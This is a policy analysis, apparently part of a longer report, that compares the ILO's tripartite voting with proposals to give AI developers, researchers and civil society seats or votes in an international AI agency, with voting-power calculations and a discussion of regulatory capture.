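Louis's study of the Governing Body also raises doubts about how often the power to dismiss is used. Members gain influence there largely by serving for a long time, because they learn the procedures, get to know the permanent staff and become the people newcomers rely on. Most employer and worker members serve at least two terms, and some stay for decades. Sánchez Madariaga of the Mexican Confederation of Workers served from 1954 to 1999. Governments replace their representatives more often, and many delegates think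 this is one reason governments have less influence in negotiations.

Long service can help people from small countries. Roy Trotman of Barbados, who did not represent any of the world's leading unions, chaired the Workers' Group from 2002 to 2011. Louis attributes Trotman's success partly to his skill and charisma and partly to his position in the international union movement.

Challengers for the workers' seats in the Governing Body have little chance against the list that the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) prepares. In 2011 three candidates stood without its endorsement, and the TUC reports that they received "derisory" votes. The ITUC also left one full seat uncontested so that a member from China's official union federation could move up from deputy. Worker members are therefore likely to keep their seats only as long as the ITUC supports them, whatever workers outside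 the unions think.

Anyone designing a new seat, whether for an industry, a profession or the public, has to decide whom its holder speaks for and who can dismiss the holder. These should be the same people. If a seat is meant for everyone a technology affects, but only one organisation's board can remove its holder, the holder represents that organisation.

The Ford Foundation urges other funders to pay for informal workers' networks to have a permanent presence in Geneva, and recommends grants without conditions. Many of these networks could not afford to attend otherwise. But if a representative's post depends on a grant, the funder can end the post by ending the grant, even if the members are satisfied with the representative.

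## Proposals to seat AI developers, researchers and civil society in an international agency

Writers on AI governance often say that technology companies need "a seat at the table", but very few would let companies vote on the rules. Some want governments to consult companies before deciding. Others would give companies a permanent place in an advisory body, or have them sign international agreements alongside states. Where a proposal includes a veto, states hold it. Most of these proposals also include researchers and civil society groups, usually in the same role as companies or a weaker one.

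Early proposals tended to list participants without specifying what powers each would have. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an international AI organisation whose design would reflect the interests and existing power of everyone involved, because they thought its rules would not win acceptance otherwise. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines four possible bodies, including a commission on frontier AI and a governance agency, and suggests that governments, non-governmental organisations, companies and universities could all take part. That description would fit both an agency in which companies only give evidence and one in which they have half the votes.

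Three later proposals are specific enough to compare with the ILO.

### Companies as signatories

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the developer Inflection AI, argued in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that a few companies controlled what AI models could do and who could use them. They thought an agreement among governments alone would fail because governments neither understood nor controlled the technology.

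Under the proposal, companies would attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They would not have the same rights as states, which act on behalf of their citizens. Governments would decide some matters without the companies and "always retain final veto power". Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society would also have seats.

Bremmer and Suleyman's plan is nearly the reverse of the ILO, where employers vote on a Convention but only the states that ratify it have to comply. Under their plan, a company would sign an agreement and have to keep it, but would have no guaranteed vote on the wording. Its influence would come from being able to refuse to sign. If an agreement would achieve little without the developer of the leading model, that developer could ask for a great deal in return for signing, while a small developer could ask for almost nothing.

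Bremmer and Suleyman did not explain whether each state would have its own veto or whether states could veto only by acting together. If each state had its own, any one of nearly two hundred governments could block a rule that all the others and every leading company accepted.

They also sketched three new bodies, none of which would need companies to vote. A scientific panel would assess AI as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the climate. The United States and China would agree on limits that a third party could monitor, using methods from arms control. A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to crises, on the model of the Financial Stability Board, in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for threats to the financial system. The new board would deal directly with the most important technology companies, much as regulators deal with the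 largest banks, but its authority would come from governments.

Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. In September 2026 he called on the leading developers to coordinate by disclosing how capable their models are "to responsible third parties" (Herrera, *Microsoft AI chief*, Fortune, 2026). He saw several obstacles to placing outside evaluators in companies, starting with finding a neutral one. By December he was saying that companies should not build models they cannot align, meaning reliably control, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

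His employer, Microsoft, has taken a similar position. *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would draw on the industry's expertise from the start but keep authority over the requirements. This position is compatible with Suleyman's 2023 proposal that companies sign international agreements, but he and Microsoft now emphasize outside checks much more than a place for companies in the negotiations.

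### Equal representation for four groups

*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a more radical plan. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation in a new organisation, which the European Union would help to launch. If equal representation means equal votes, states would have a quarter of the votes, compared with half at the ILO.

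Bayer proposes limiting the organisation to preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. It would not deal with privacy, bias or market regulation, on which worldwide agreement is much less likely. A short set of principles would apply to everyone, and regions or industries could agree on stricter rules among themselves. Two emergency bodies could meet within hours if a model became dangerous.

States would have a veto over "foundational standards" but not over technical enforcement. Companies would help regulate access to their models but could not define the categories of risk alone. How much power the veto gives states depends largely on what counts as a foundational standard. For example, states could veto a rule that no developer may release a model that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon. But deciding whether a particular model breaks that rule seems to be enforcement,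 so states would have no veto, even though the decision could cost a company billions or endanger the public. Bayer does not settle who would decide what counts as a foundational standard, or whether one state could use the veto alone.

The organisation would enforce the principles through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software use a company's model. It would license the APIs of high-risk models. A developer or user who broke the principles could lose their licence or access, or appear on a public list of offenders. Bayer also proposes an internet domain, .aiapi, so that anyone could see which APIs had a certificate.

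This would avoid the need for states to ratify a treaty or punish offenders. But Bayer accepts that it would miss unregistered APIs, copies and models that run inside closed systems. A developer that used its most capable model only for its own research would therefore escape the main sanction. Enforcement would also rely on companies to cut off customers, so the companies that voted on the rules would do much of the enforcing.

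Bayer recognises that large developers or powerful states could capture such an organisation, and proposes safeguards including rotating seats, open nominations to working groups, rights of appeal and public comment before important decisions. Rotation stops one person or company from keeping a seat, but successive holders can still represent the same interest. The researchers' quarter would be especially vulnerable to capture, since many leading AI researchers work for developers or depend on them for funding and computing power. Without a rule on independence, some of the researchers' votes could become extra company votes, much as Soviet managers' votes at the ILO were in practice extra government votes.

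### The ILO as a model

Explicit comparisons with the ILO are very rare in proposals for an AI agency. Bayer drew on four other organisations: the ones that coordinate internet addresses, write engineering standards, inspect nuclear sites and regulate trade. Bremmer and Suleyman looked to climate science, arms control and finance. The clearest reference to the ILO's structure is one sentence in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China.

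Huang compares four kinds of organisation: bodies run by states, bodies run by technical experts, non-governmental organisations, and joint projects such as the CERN physics laboratory. He concludes that states should run an AI organisation, with binding rules under a treaty, and that it should borrow some features from the other three. One such feature is an advisory council modelled on the ILO, in which affected communities, technology developers and member states would each have an equal voice.

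The post states that the ILO gives governments, employers and workers one vote each, but governments have two. Huang's equal thirds are closer to the weighting in ILO committees. But employers and workers who lose an argument in committee can still vote against the text in the plenary, whereas developers and communities on Huang's council could only advise.

Huang proposes the council because governments rarely hear from the people a technology affects when they negotiate with each other. He gives the example of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group whose 2023 call to pause the training of more powerful models attracted over thirty thousand signatures and influenced the agenda of the first AI summit but produced no regulation. A permanent council would give such groups a regular hearing, but governments would not have to act on what they heard. "Affected communities" could also include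 almost everyone, so somebody would have to choose which organisations speak for them.

Developers might have more power in the specialised bodies that Huang also proposes, one to evaluate frontier models and another to share computing power. Each body would have its own voting rules, which he does not specify. States could therefore give developers votes in these bodies while reserving decisions on binding rules for themselves.

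The one proposal that cites the ILO leaves out its most unusual feature, which is that private members vote on treaties. A different proposal comes closest to such a vote, but it does not draw on the ILO. A likely reason is that most writers start from the dangers of AI and so look for organisations that inspect dangerous technology. The ILO itself inspects very little, and its private members represent employers and workers, two bargaining sides with no obvious equivalent in AI.

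### What companies may do in existing forums

Companies can take part in the United Nations' AI meetings but not in its decisions. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue, which lasts two days, first met in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society exchange views there and discuss the panel's reports, but they do not negotiate treaties, so even governments have nothing binding to vote on. The panel's forty members serve as individuals, so a company cannot hold a seat on it.

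Six months before that meeting, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, urged the UN to use the Dialogue to prepare an international framework that states would later negotiate. They wrote that companies need a seat "as active stakeholders, not bystanders offering voluntary disclosure". They proposed that companies send written evidence and join a small group advising on procedure, but that governments keep full control of the negotiated text.

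The Security Council's members have heard outside experts too. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four of their meetings on AI between July 2023 and April 2025, with nine experts in all and no votes. One of the first two experts was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. On 23 September 2026, the heads of major AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, appealed to the UN to regulate AI, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

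The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, admits companies as members but gives votes only to member states. A comparison by the International Coffee Organization describes three main categories of non-state member: sector members, which can be companies of any size; associates, which are smaller firms with a narrower role; and more than 160 universities and research institutes. Companies work with governments in study groups to draft technical recommendations, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law.

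The international AI summits began in Britain in 2023. Companies attend by invitation and can sign their own commitments, as sixteen did in Seoul in May 2024, separately from the governments' declaration. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests that a core group of countries should lead the work on advanced AI, with major AI companies as observers. It does not make entirely clear whether the observers would help draft agreements. It also says that choosing the leading countries and companies would be difficult, and mentions technical capability, research infrastructure, experience of governance and geographical balance as possible criteria. The League of Nations had the same difficulty in 1922 when it ranked states by industrial importance.

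China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most firmly limited to states. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that by November it had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement.

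Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has reviewed the agreement article by article. A Council of member states makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, which is at least 20 of the 29. If 20 attend and all of them vote, 14 votes can carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) No company, researcher or civil society group has a vote.

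Companies also cannot become observers under the WAICO agreement, which reserves that status for non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, reports this in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Companies may give WAICO money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims, but only states vote. The ILO, by contrast, lets private parties vote although only states pay.

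The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could probably create something like Huang's advisory council without amending the agreement.

| Proposal or forum | What companies may do | What states keep |
|---|---|---|
| Bremmer and Suleyman | Attend summits and sign agreements | A final veto, and some subjects to themselves |
| Bayer | Share decisions equally with states, researchers and civil society | A veto over foundational standards |
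| Huang | Advise, with an equal voice on a council | All binding decisions |
| UN Global Dialogue | Speak and contribute evidence | Any later negotiation |
| *The Future of the AI Summit Series* | Observe | Leadership of the core group |
| ITU | Join study groups as sector members or associates | All votes |
| WAICO | Give money, with the Council's approval | All votes |

### What the developers are asking for

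The leading developers have published many plans for regulation, but they have not campaigned for votes in an international agency. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). They also wanted the United States to lead. Amodei called for a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. The aviation agency does not give aircraft makers a vote on whether their planes are safe.

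In September Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, comparable to an employee's. Herrera reports that Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, which they would help to write. He wanted democratic governments to negotiate agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

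The proposals of November 2026 do not ask for a company vote either, as far as the published accounts show. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation that would let governments block risky training and require companies to accept outside testing and evaluators on their premises.

Under OpenAI's proposal, put forward by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, developers would instead agree on common limits to what their models can do. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a defined milestone. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but asks whether the companies, governments or an independent body would check compliance.

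If developers settled the limits among themselves, they would have more power than a vote would give them. Each could refuse to join, and the others might then abandon the agreement for fear of falling behind. Governments that joined later would receive a finished text, much as they did with the main articles of the ILO's platform Convention. Governments could have voted that Convention down, but a pact among companies would not need their approval, except perhaps to comply with competition law. AI executives have suggested that a coordinated slowdown would need the US government's consent because of competition law.

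Fauchet does not trust the industry to police itself, but wants the leading companies to agree on limits before there is a worldwide agreement. This would be quick, but it would also let the companies choose the starting point for every later negotiation.

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to sign agreements so that the agreements would bind them. On 29 September 2026 the executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen is a critic of the companies, but if this description is right, the episode shows that a company's signature can commit it to very little.

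### Expertise, control and compliance

An agency can learn what AI companies know by hearing from them or inspecting them, without giving them a vote. This weakens the simplest argument for a vote, which is that developers know things governments do not, such as how they trained a model, what it did in tests and which safeguards failed. The agency may learn more from inspecting companies than from giving them a vote, since a company with a vote can still withhold its worst results. Developers' recent offers weaken the argument further. If evaluators can work inside Anthropic with an employee's access, governments depend less on what the company chooses to tell them.

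A vote would add to expert advice only when the other members hear that advice and ignore it. The ILO's members, for example, corrected the faulty tonnage figures in the fishing treaty only after opponents had withheld their votes. An AI agency could make a similar mistake by setting a limit on computing power that covers harmless models and misses dangerous ones. Companies without votes could point out the mistake but could not make the other members fix it.

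A stronger argument for giving companies a vote is that they control the technology. A government that signs a nuclear treaty usually owns or licenses the reactors, while private companies train and run the most capable AI models. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that an agreement without the companies was "doomed to fail". This supports making the companies accept obligations, but not necessarily letting them vote on those obligations. Governments regulate airlines, banks and drug makers without owning them. The argument is stronger internationally, because most states in an AI agency would have no frontier developer within their borders and so no direct power over one, but the agency could work through the few governments that do have such power.

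Supporters also expect companies to comply more readily with rules they helped make. Bremmer and Suleyman thought early involvement would produce a more cooperative relationship and fewer harsh measures later. The ILO offers only mixed support for this, since employers helped rewrite the fishing treaty but few states have ratified it. Competition is another difficulty for AI because, as Fauchet points out, a company that keeps to a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them. A developer would be tempted to break even a limit it had voted for if it suspected that others were doing so, but it might comply with one it had opposed if inspectors were checking every company.

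Giving companies a vote could also make their influence more open. Companies without a vote can still lobby governments in private, as platform companies did over the European Union's directive. If an AI agency published its votes, as the ILO does, a company's vote against a safety rule would be public. But the company could still lobby governments as well, and probably would, so its vote would reveal only part of its influence.

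### Mandate and resistance

Bremmer and Suleyman concede that technology companies may not draw legitimacy from democracy, a social contract or the provision of public goods, which is the main objection to seating them. The head of an AI developer answers to a board and investors, whom the public cannot dismiss, whereas the leaders of an employers' federation answer to its members.

This objection also applies to civil society and researchers. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that people who take part in consultations on AI have mostly selected themselves, so their conclusions may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. One mixed forum it cites is the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, universities, media organisations and campaign groups and has arranged agreements on generative AI. Self-selection matters little there because the agreements are non-binding.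 It would matter much more in the review boards, also mentioned in the paper, that some people have proposed for decisions about releasing risky models.

Giving companies votes would also favour a few countries. Camelli and de Mooij cite ITU figures showing that American and Chinese companies operate over 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations worldwide use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no major computing hub. They warn that small states could have to negotiate with companies as well as other governments. The ILO avoids this imbalance by giving every country's employers one vote. If an AI agency gave votes only to frontier developers, most would go to American and Chinese companies, whose governments already have the strongest negotiating position.

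Many states would probably refuse to share votes with companies. WAICO's 38 founding members have joined an organisation that gives companies no vote, and any other worldwide agency would need many of the same states. CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, finds that China favours the parts of the international system that states control over those that include other groups. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, voiced a similar objection at WAICO's launch, saying that neither "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could govern AI and that every nation needed a seat (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

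Western governments have been more willing to invite companies to meetings, but they have not offered them votes on treaties. To do so, they would have to give up some of their own share of the vote, as governments did when they created the ILO in 1919. Organised workers had bargaining power at the time because they could strike or rebel. AI developers have some today because governments want safety and access to technology from them, but states can also tax them, license them and restrict their supply of chips.

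Some in the labour movement object for a different reason. In June 2026, Luc Van den Brande told the ILO's Conference that technology giants "must not overrule tripartism as a fourth decisive actor" (*Statement by Luc Van den Brande at the 114th Session*). He spoke for the European Centre for Workers' Questions, which represents 71 workers' organisations in 30 countries. He was discussing the ILO, not votes in a separate AI agency. He also asked that the companies answer for their conduct in a representative dialogue between employers and workers, so he did not want to shut them out.

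His objection would still apply to an AI agency that made rules about work. A developer with a vote there could help decide how employers may use AI to manage staff, a question that governments, employers and workers decide together at the ILO. Unlike a technology company at the ILO, the developer would not have to win over other employers first, and there might be no workers' delegate to vote against it.

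## Testing ILO voting rules on an AI agency

No international agency gives AI developers their own votes on a treaty, so this section tests the ILO's rules on a hypothetical agency. It has 187 member states, like the ILO, and an assembly that adopts standards for the most capable AI models by two-thirds of the votes cast. A standard binds only the states that ratify it. A council of 56 members runs the agency between assemblies, and a director and inspectors carry out its decisions. This section assumes that every delegate attends and votes yes or no, so nobody can defeat a standard by abstaining.

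### Votes and voting power

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had votes in the Council of what is now the European Union, but they could never change a result. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) cites the case to show that a member's share of the votes may differ greatly from its power.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, measures how often a party's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. It assumes that the parties declare their support for a text one at a time, in random order, and that the pivotal party is the one whose votes bring the total to two-thirds. A party's index is the share of possible orders in which it is pivotal. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains that if the keenest supporters join first, the pivotal party is the least enthusiastic one whose votes the others need, so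 it can ask for the most in return.

In this test, the votes are split 2:1:1 as in the ILO, with developers in the employers' place and "the public" in the workers'. Three parties can join in six orders. If governments join first, whoever joins next is pivotal, so developers and the public are each pivotal once. Governments are pivotal in the other four orders, because the other two parties have only half the votes between them. Governments therefore have an index of 4/6, or 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each. The table gives the results for other shares, with researchers as the fourth party where there is one.

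| Shares of the votes, governments first | Governments' index | Index of each other party | Parties needed to adopt a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1:1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | Governments and one other |
| 1:1:1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Any two |
| 2:1:1:1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Governments and two others |
| 3:1:1:1 | 3/4 | 1/12 | Governments and one other |
| 1:1:1:1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Any three |

With equal thirds, which Gompers wanted in 1919, developers and the public could adopt a standard over the opposition of every government if exactly two-thirds of the vote were enough. If the rule required more than two-thirds, no two parties would have enough votes, and each of the three would have a veto. The index is 1/3 for each party in both cases, so it does not show whether a party can be outvoted.

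Adding researchers to the 2:1:1 agency cuts the developers' share of the votes from 25 to 20 per cent but leaves their index at 1/6. Governments lose voting power to the researchers because they now need two allies instead of one. At the ILO, a fourth party would make it harder for employers to block a Convention, but the calculation behind that result let governments split their votes, while this one treats them as a single bloc.

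### When governments disagree

Governments seldom all vote the same way. In the next table, the shares stay at 2:1:1, and any group that does not vote as a bloc counts as a very large number of separate voters.

| Who votes as a bloc | Governments | Developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Developers and the public | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| Developers only | 44% | 33% | 22% |
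| Nobody | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The figure for developers voting alone as a bloc is easy to check. The other delegates hold 75 per cent of the votes. The developers are pivotal if between 41.7 and 66.7 per cent of all votes are already in favour when they join. That range covers 25 of the other delegates' 75 percentage points, or one-third. Petróczy gives the general formula for a simple majority as w/(1 − w), where w is the bloc's share of the votes. The formula also holds under a two-thirds rule for any bloc with no more than a third of the votes.

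If developers stayed united while everyone else split up, they could thus double their index from 17 to 33 per cent without gaining a vote. A handful of companies can agree on a position more easily than the employers of 187 countries, who have often been divided at the ILO. But the companies also compete fiercely, and a rule that burdens one may help another.

These figures are better for comparing voting rules than for predicting votes. Napel points out that shared interests, persuasion and friendship can matter more than the rules in any one decision. The figures also depend on the index used. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index, which treats all coalitions as equally likely, because the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the influence of the largest member when it faces many small ones. In Petróczy's example, a voter with 20 per cent of the votes faces 100 equal small voters under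 a simple majority. Its power is 25 per cent by the Shapley-Shubik index and 74 per cent by the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf figure is so high because the index assumes that the small voters decide independently, as if each tossed a coin, and so nearly cancel one another out, which does not describe governments that caucus in regional groups.

### Filling the developers' seats

The ILO's rule of one employer delegate per country would give frontier developers very few votes. Suppose that ten of the 187 states have a frontier developer, and that the agency keeps the ILO's pairing rule, under which a private delegate without a counterpart cannot vote. Governments would then have 374 votes, developers ten and the public ten, so developers would hold 2.5 per cent of the 394 votes. Governments voting together could pass anything without the other groups, so the developers' voting power index would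 be zero, like Luxembourg's.

Without the pairing rule, all 187 countries could send a voting delegate for the public, which would bring the total to 571 votes and the two-thirds mark to 381. The 374 government votes would fall seven short. Either the ten developers or the 187 public delegates could supply the difference, so the two groups have equal power by the index, at 1/6 each. But if just two governments voted no, the developers would lose that power, because the remaining 370 government votes and the developers' ten would total 380, one too few.

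A country without a frontier developer could instead fill its industry seat with a business that uses AI. Industry would then have its full quarter of the assembly's votes, but nearly all its delegates would represent customers of the frontier developers.

The council raises the opposite problem. Suppose it copies the ILO's Governing Body, with 28 government members and 14 each for developers and the public, and frontier developers elect the industry's 14. If there were only five frontier developers, four could have three seats each and the fifth two. A company with three seats would have three times as many votes as any government on the council, and 159 member states would have no seat. Limiting each company to one seat would leave nine for smaller developers, which might want quite different rules.

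An agency could also weight the industry's votes by computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The table converts these estimates, published in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), into votes. It measures computing power in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips and assumes that the industry group decides its position by simple majority.

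| Developer | Computing power (millions of H100s) | Share of the group's votes | Index within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 26% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19% | 13% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 16% | 13% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 10% | 13% |

OpenAI and DeepMind together have a majority, and any other majority requires at least three companies. SpaceXAI therefore has as much power as Anthropic, with about half as many votes. If the group had a quarter of the agency's votes and each company cast its share separately, OpenAI would have about 7 per cent of the agency's votes.

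All five belong to American companies. They would share one vote under national delegations but hold all of the industry's votes under this scheme. The estimates leave out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so an actual agency would have to count more companies and obtain their figures.

Even the figures for these five are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind has the computing power of between about 1.0 and 2.5 million H100s. If the lowest estimate were correct and the other companies' figures stayed the same, OpenAI and DeepMind would no longer have a joint majority, but OpenAI and Anthropic would.

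The agency would also have to decide whether to count the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so counting ownership would move most of the votes to cloud companies. If the agency counted use, a rental contract could shift votes from one company to another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement by Anthropic to rent a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents from xAI, now SpaceXAI. On the 2025 figures, that deal would raise Anthropic's share of the group's votes from 19 to 24 per cent and halve SpaceXAI's to 5 per cent.

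The League of Nations had similar trouble measuring industrial importance, but a state could not gain a seat by renting a railway. There is a precedent for weighting votes by use. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough note, lists Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation, as having weighted members' votes by how much they used the system. Intelsat wanted its members to use more satellite capacity, whereas an AI agency might want to limit how much computing power developers use. Weighting votes by use would then give the most votes to the companies with the most to lose from a limit.

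National delegations protect small states but give frontier developers a vote that rarely affects the outcome. A worldwide electorate gives a few companies real power, and weighting votes by computing power concentrates it further. For anyone who wants developers to take part in decisions, the least bad choice seems to be a worldwide electorate with a limit of one seat per company, and perhaps two per home country. The agency would still have to define a frontier developer, and a company just below the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the definition.

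### Who would sit across from the developers

Employers and workers bargain with each other in their own countries, outside the ILO. Workers can strike, employers can refuse a raise, and union members soon notice a bad deal. A worker delegate in Geneva therefore has a reason to resist the employers and a good idea of what they are doing, but no group has a comparable relationship with AI developers.

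AI companies' employees come closest to filling the role of worker delegates in the ILO. They know what happens inside the companies and could stop work. But they bargain mainly over pay and conditions, and those who hold shares gain when the company grows. Some would speak up about safety, but their delegates would not reliably oppose the company.

Researchers understand the technology, but developers employ or fund many of them. Bayer's proposal implies an agency in which states, developers, researchers and civil society each have a quarter of the votes. If the researchers always voted with the developers, the pair would have half the votes and an index of 2/3, while states and civil society would each have an index of 1/6. Developers would then have the same position as governments under the 2:1:1 rule. To block any standard, they would need the votes of only slightly more than a third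 of the researchers.

If votes were split 2:1:1:1, the same alliance would mainly hurt civil society. Governments would have 40 per cent of the votes, developers and researchers together 40, and civil society 20. Governments and the alliance could pass a measure together, but neither could pass one without the other, even with civil society's support. Civil society's index would therefore fall from 1/6 to zero.

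An independence rule could reduce the danger by excluding anyone a developer had paid in recent years, but it would also exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, for example, lists thirty authors and their employers. Two worked at Google DeepMind, and most of the others at universities and research institutes. Because academics and company staff write policy papers together in this field, the rule would exclude almost nobody unless it were strict, in which case few candidates would remain.

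The public has the strongest claim to the seat but is the hardest group to represent. Nearly everyone may suffer if a model causes a disaster, but the people AI affects have no organisation to which they pay dues and whose leaders they can vote out. Those who want states alone to decide can answer that governments already represent the public. Vandervelde argued similarly in 1919 that government delegates would speak for consumers. This answer is weaker for a government that nobody elected, or one that hopes its own country's developers will win the AI race.

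### Ayres and Braithwaite's third party

In *Tripartism* (1991), the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite borrowed the ILO's word for a different arrangement, in which a public interest group joins the regulator and the regulated firm as the third party. They developed the idea in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

They start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator wants a firm to remove sulphur from its smoke. The table shows how many tons the firm removes in a year and what that costs it.

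| | Firm complies in good faith | Firm evades the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator is flexible | 100 tons, $2 million | 50 tons, $1 million |
| Regulator insists on every rule | 125 tons, $4 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves money by evading, and the regulator removes more sulphur by insisting on every rule, whatever the other side does. If they deal with each other only once, they end up with 75 tons of sulphur removed at a cost to the firm of $3 million, which is worse for both than 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet year after year, each can punish the other's bad faith the next time, and cooperation can last.

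Regular dealings also give the firm time to win the regulator over, so that the regulator stays flexible while the firm evades the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, which were less likely to prosecute if they dealt with few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. An AI agency would probably meet all four conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the findings fit useful cooperation as well as they fit capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry.

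Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give a public interest group three powers but no vote. The group can see everything the regulator sees, sit in when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and prosecute the firm if the regulator does not. Ayres and Braithwaite designed the scheme for enforcing rules a legislature has already settled, and thought a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones.

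Capture is more expensive when several groups can each prosecute on their own. Suppose that breaking a safety rule is worth $50 million to a developer and that winning over the regulator costs $20 million. If only the regulator can prosecute, the developer comes out ahead. If two independent groups can also prosecute, the developer has to win over all three, because any one of them can go to court. If each group costs as much to win over as the regulator, the total is $60 million, which is more than breaking the rule is worth.

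Votes give much weaker protection. On the 56-member council, 19 votes block a proposal that needs two-thirds. Developers with 14 seats need only five more votes, and can seek them from whichever members are easiest to win over. If they can find those five votes elsewhere, they can still block proposals after an incorruptible group joins the council, but giving that group the right to prosecute could defeat them.

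A company may also capture public interest groups. Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups ready to replace any that is captured, much as the threat of a new competitor can hold down a monopolist's prices. They mention two ways of choosing the groups in their notes. Political parties could say in their election programmes which groups they would favour, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, and the state would recognise the groups that collected the most. Member states of an AI agency could try either method at home. Both would give the public's representatives something like a constituency, but only in countries with free elections or free associations.

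The third party could be a business instead of a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms might defend the quality of cars, and that flour millers might challenge a cosy arrangement over wheat prices. Their notes add that insurers have pressed for tough safety standards because they pay for accidents. Businesses that buy AI models, and insurers that cover them, could play the same role for ordinary faults. They would help less with a catastrophe, because the victims might have no dealings with the developer or its customers, and the losses might far exceed what any insurer could pay.

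Money is another limit. When one of the book's two authors worked for Australia's federation of consumer groups in the early 1980s, the federation could afford to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It asked some of the others for drafts and minutes so that it could step in later. The book concludes that legal rights do little for a weak group that cannot hire experts, and that the state should pay for those experts.

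One objection is that a public interest group may be too zealous and prosecute firms that are cooperating, because its supporters enjoy a fight. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups become more practical once they have real power. Scholz found that American workplace safety enforcement was less effective in states where workers were more involved, which he measured by the number of complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their reforms would probably not make regulation serve the general welfare better. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves call their case purely theoretical.

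Secrecy is the most serious difficulty for AI. Rival groups can expose a bad bargain only if they know its terms, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the information to reach every member of every group. But an inspector's report might contain details of how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, or of weaknesses in a developer's security. The agency could limit such reports to a few vetted representatives, but outsiders could not then check whether those representatives had been won over, which would make the protection against capture much weaker.

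### Ownership, conflicts of interest and speed

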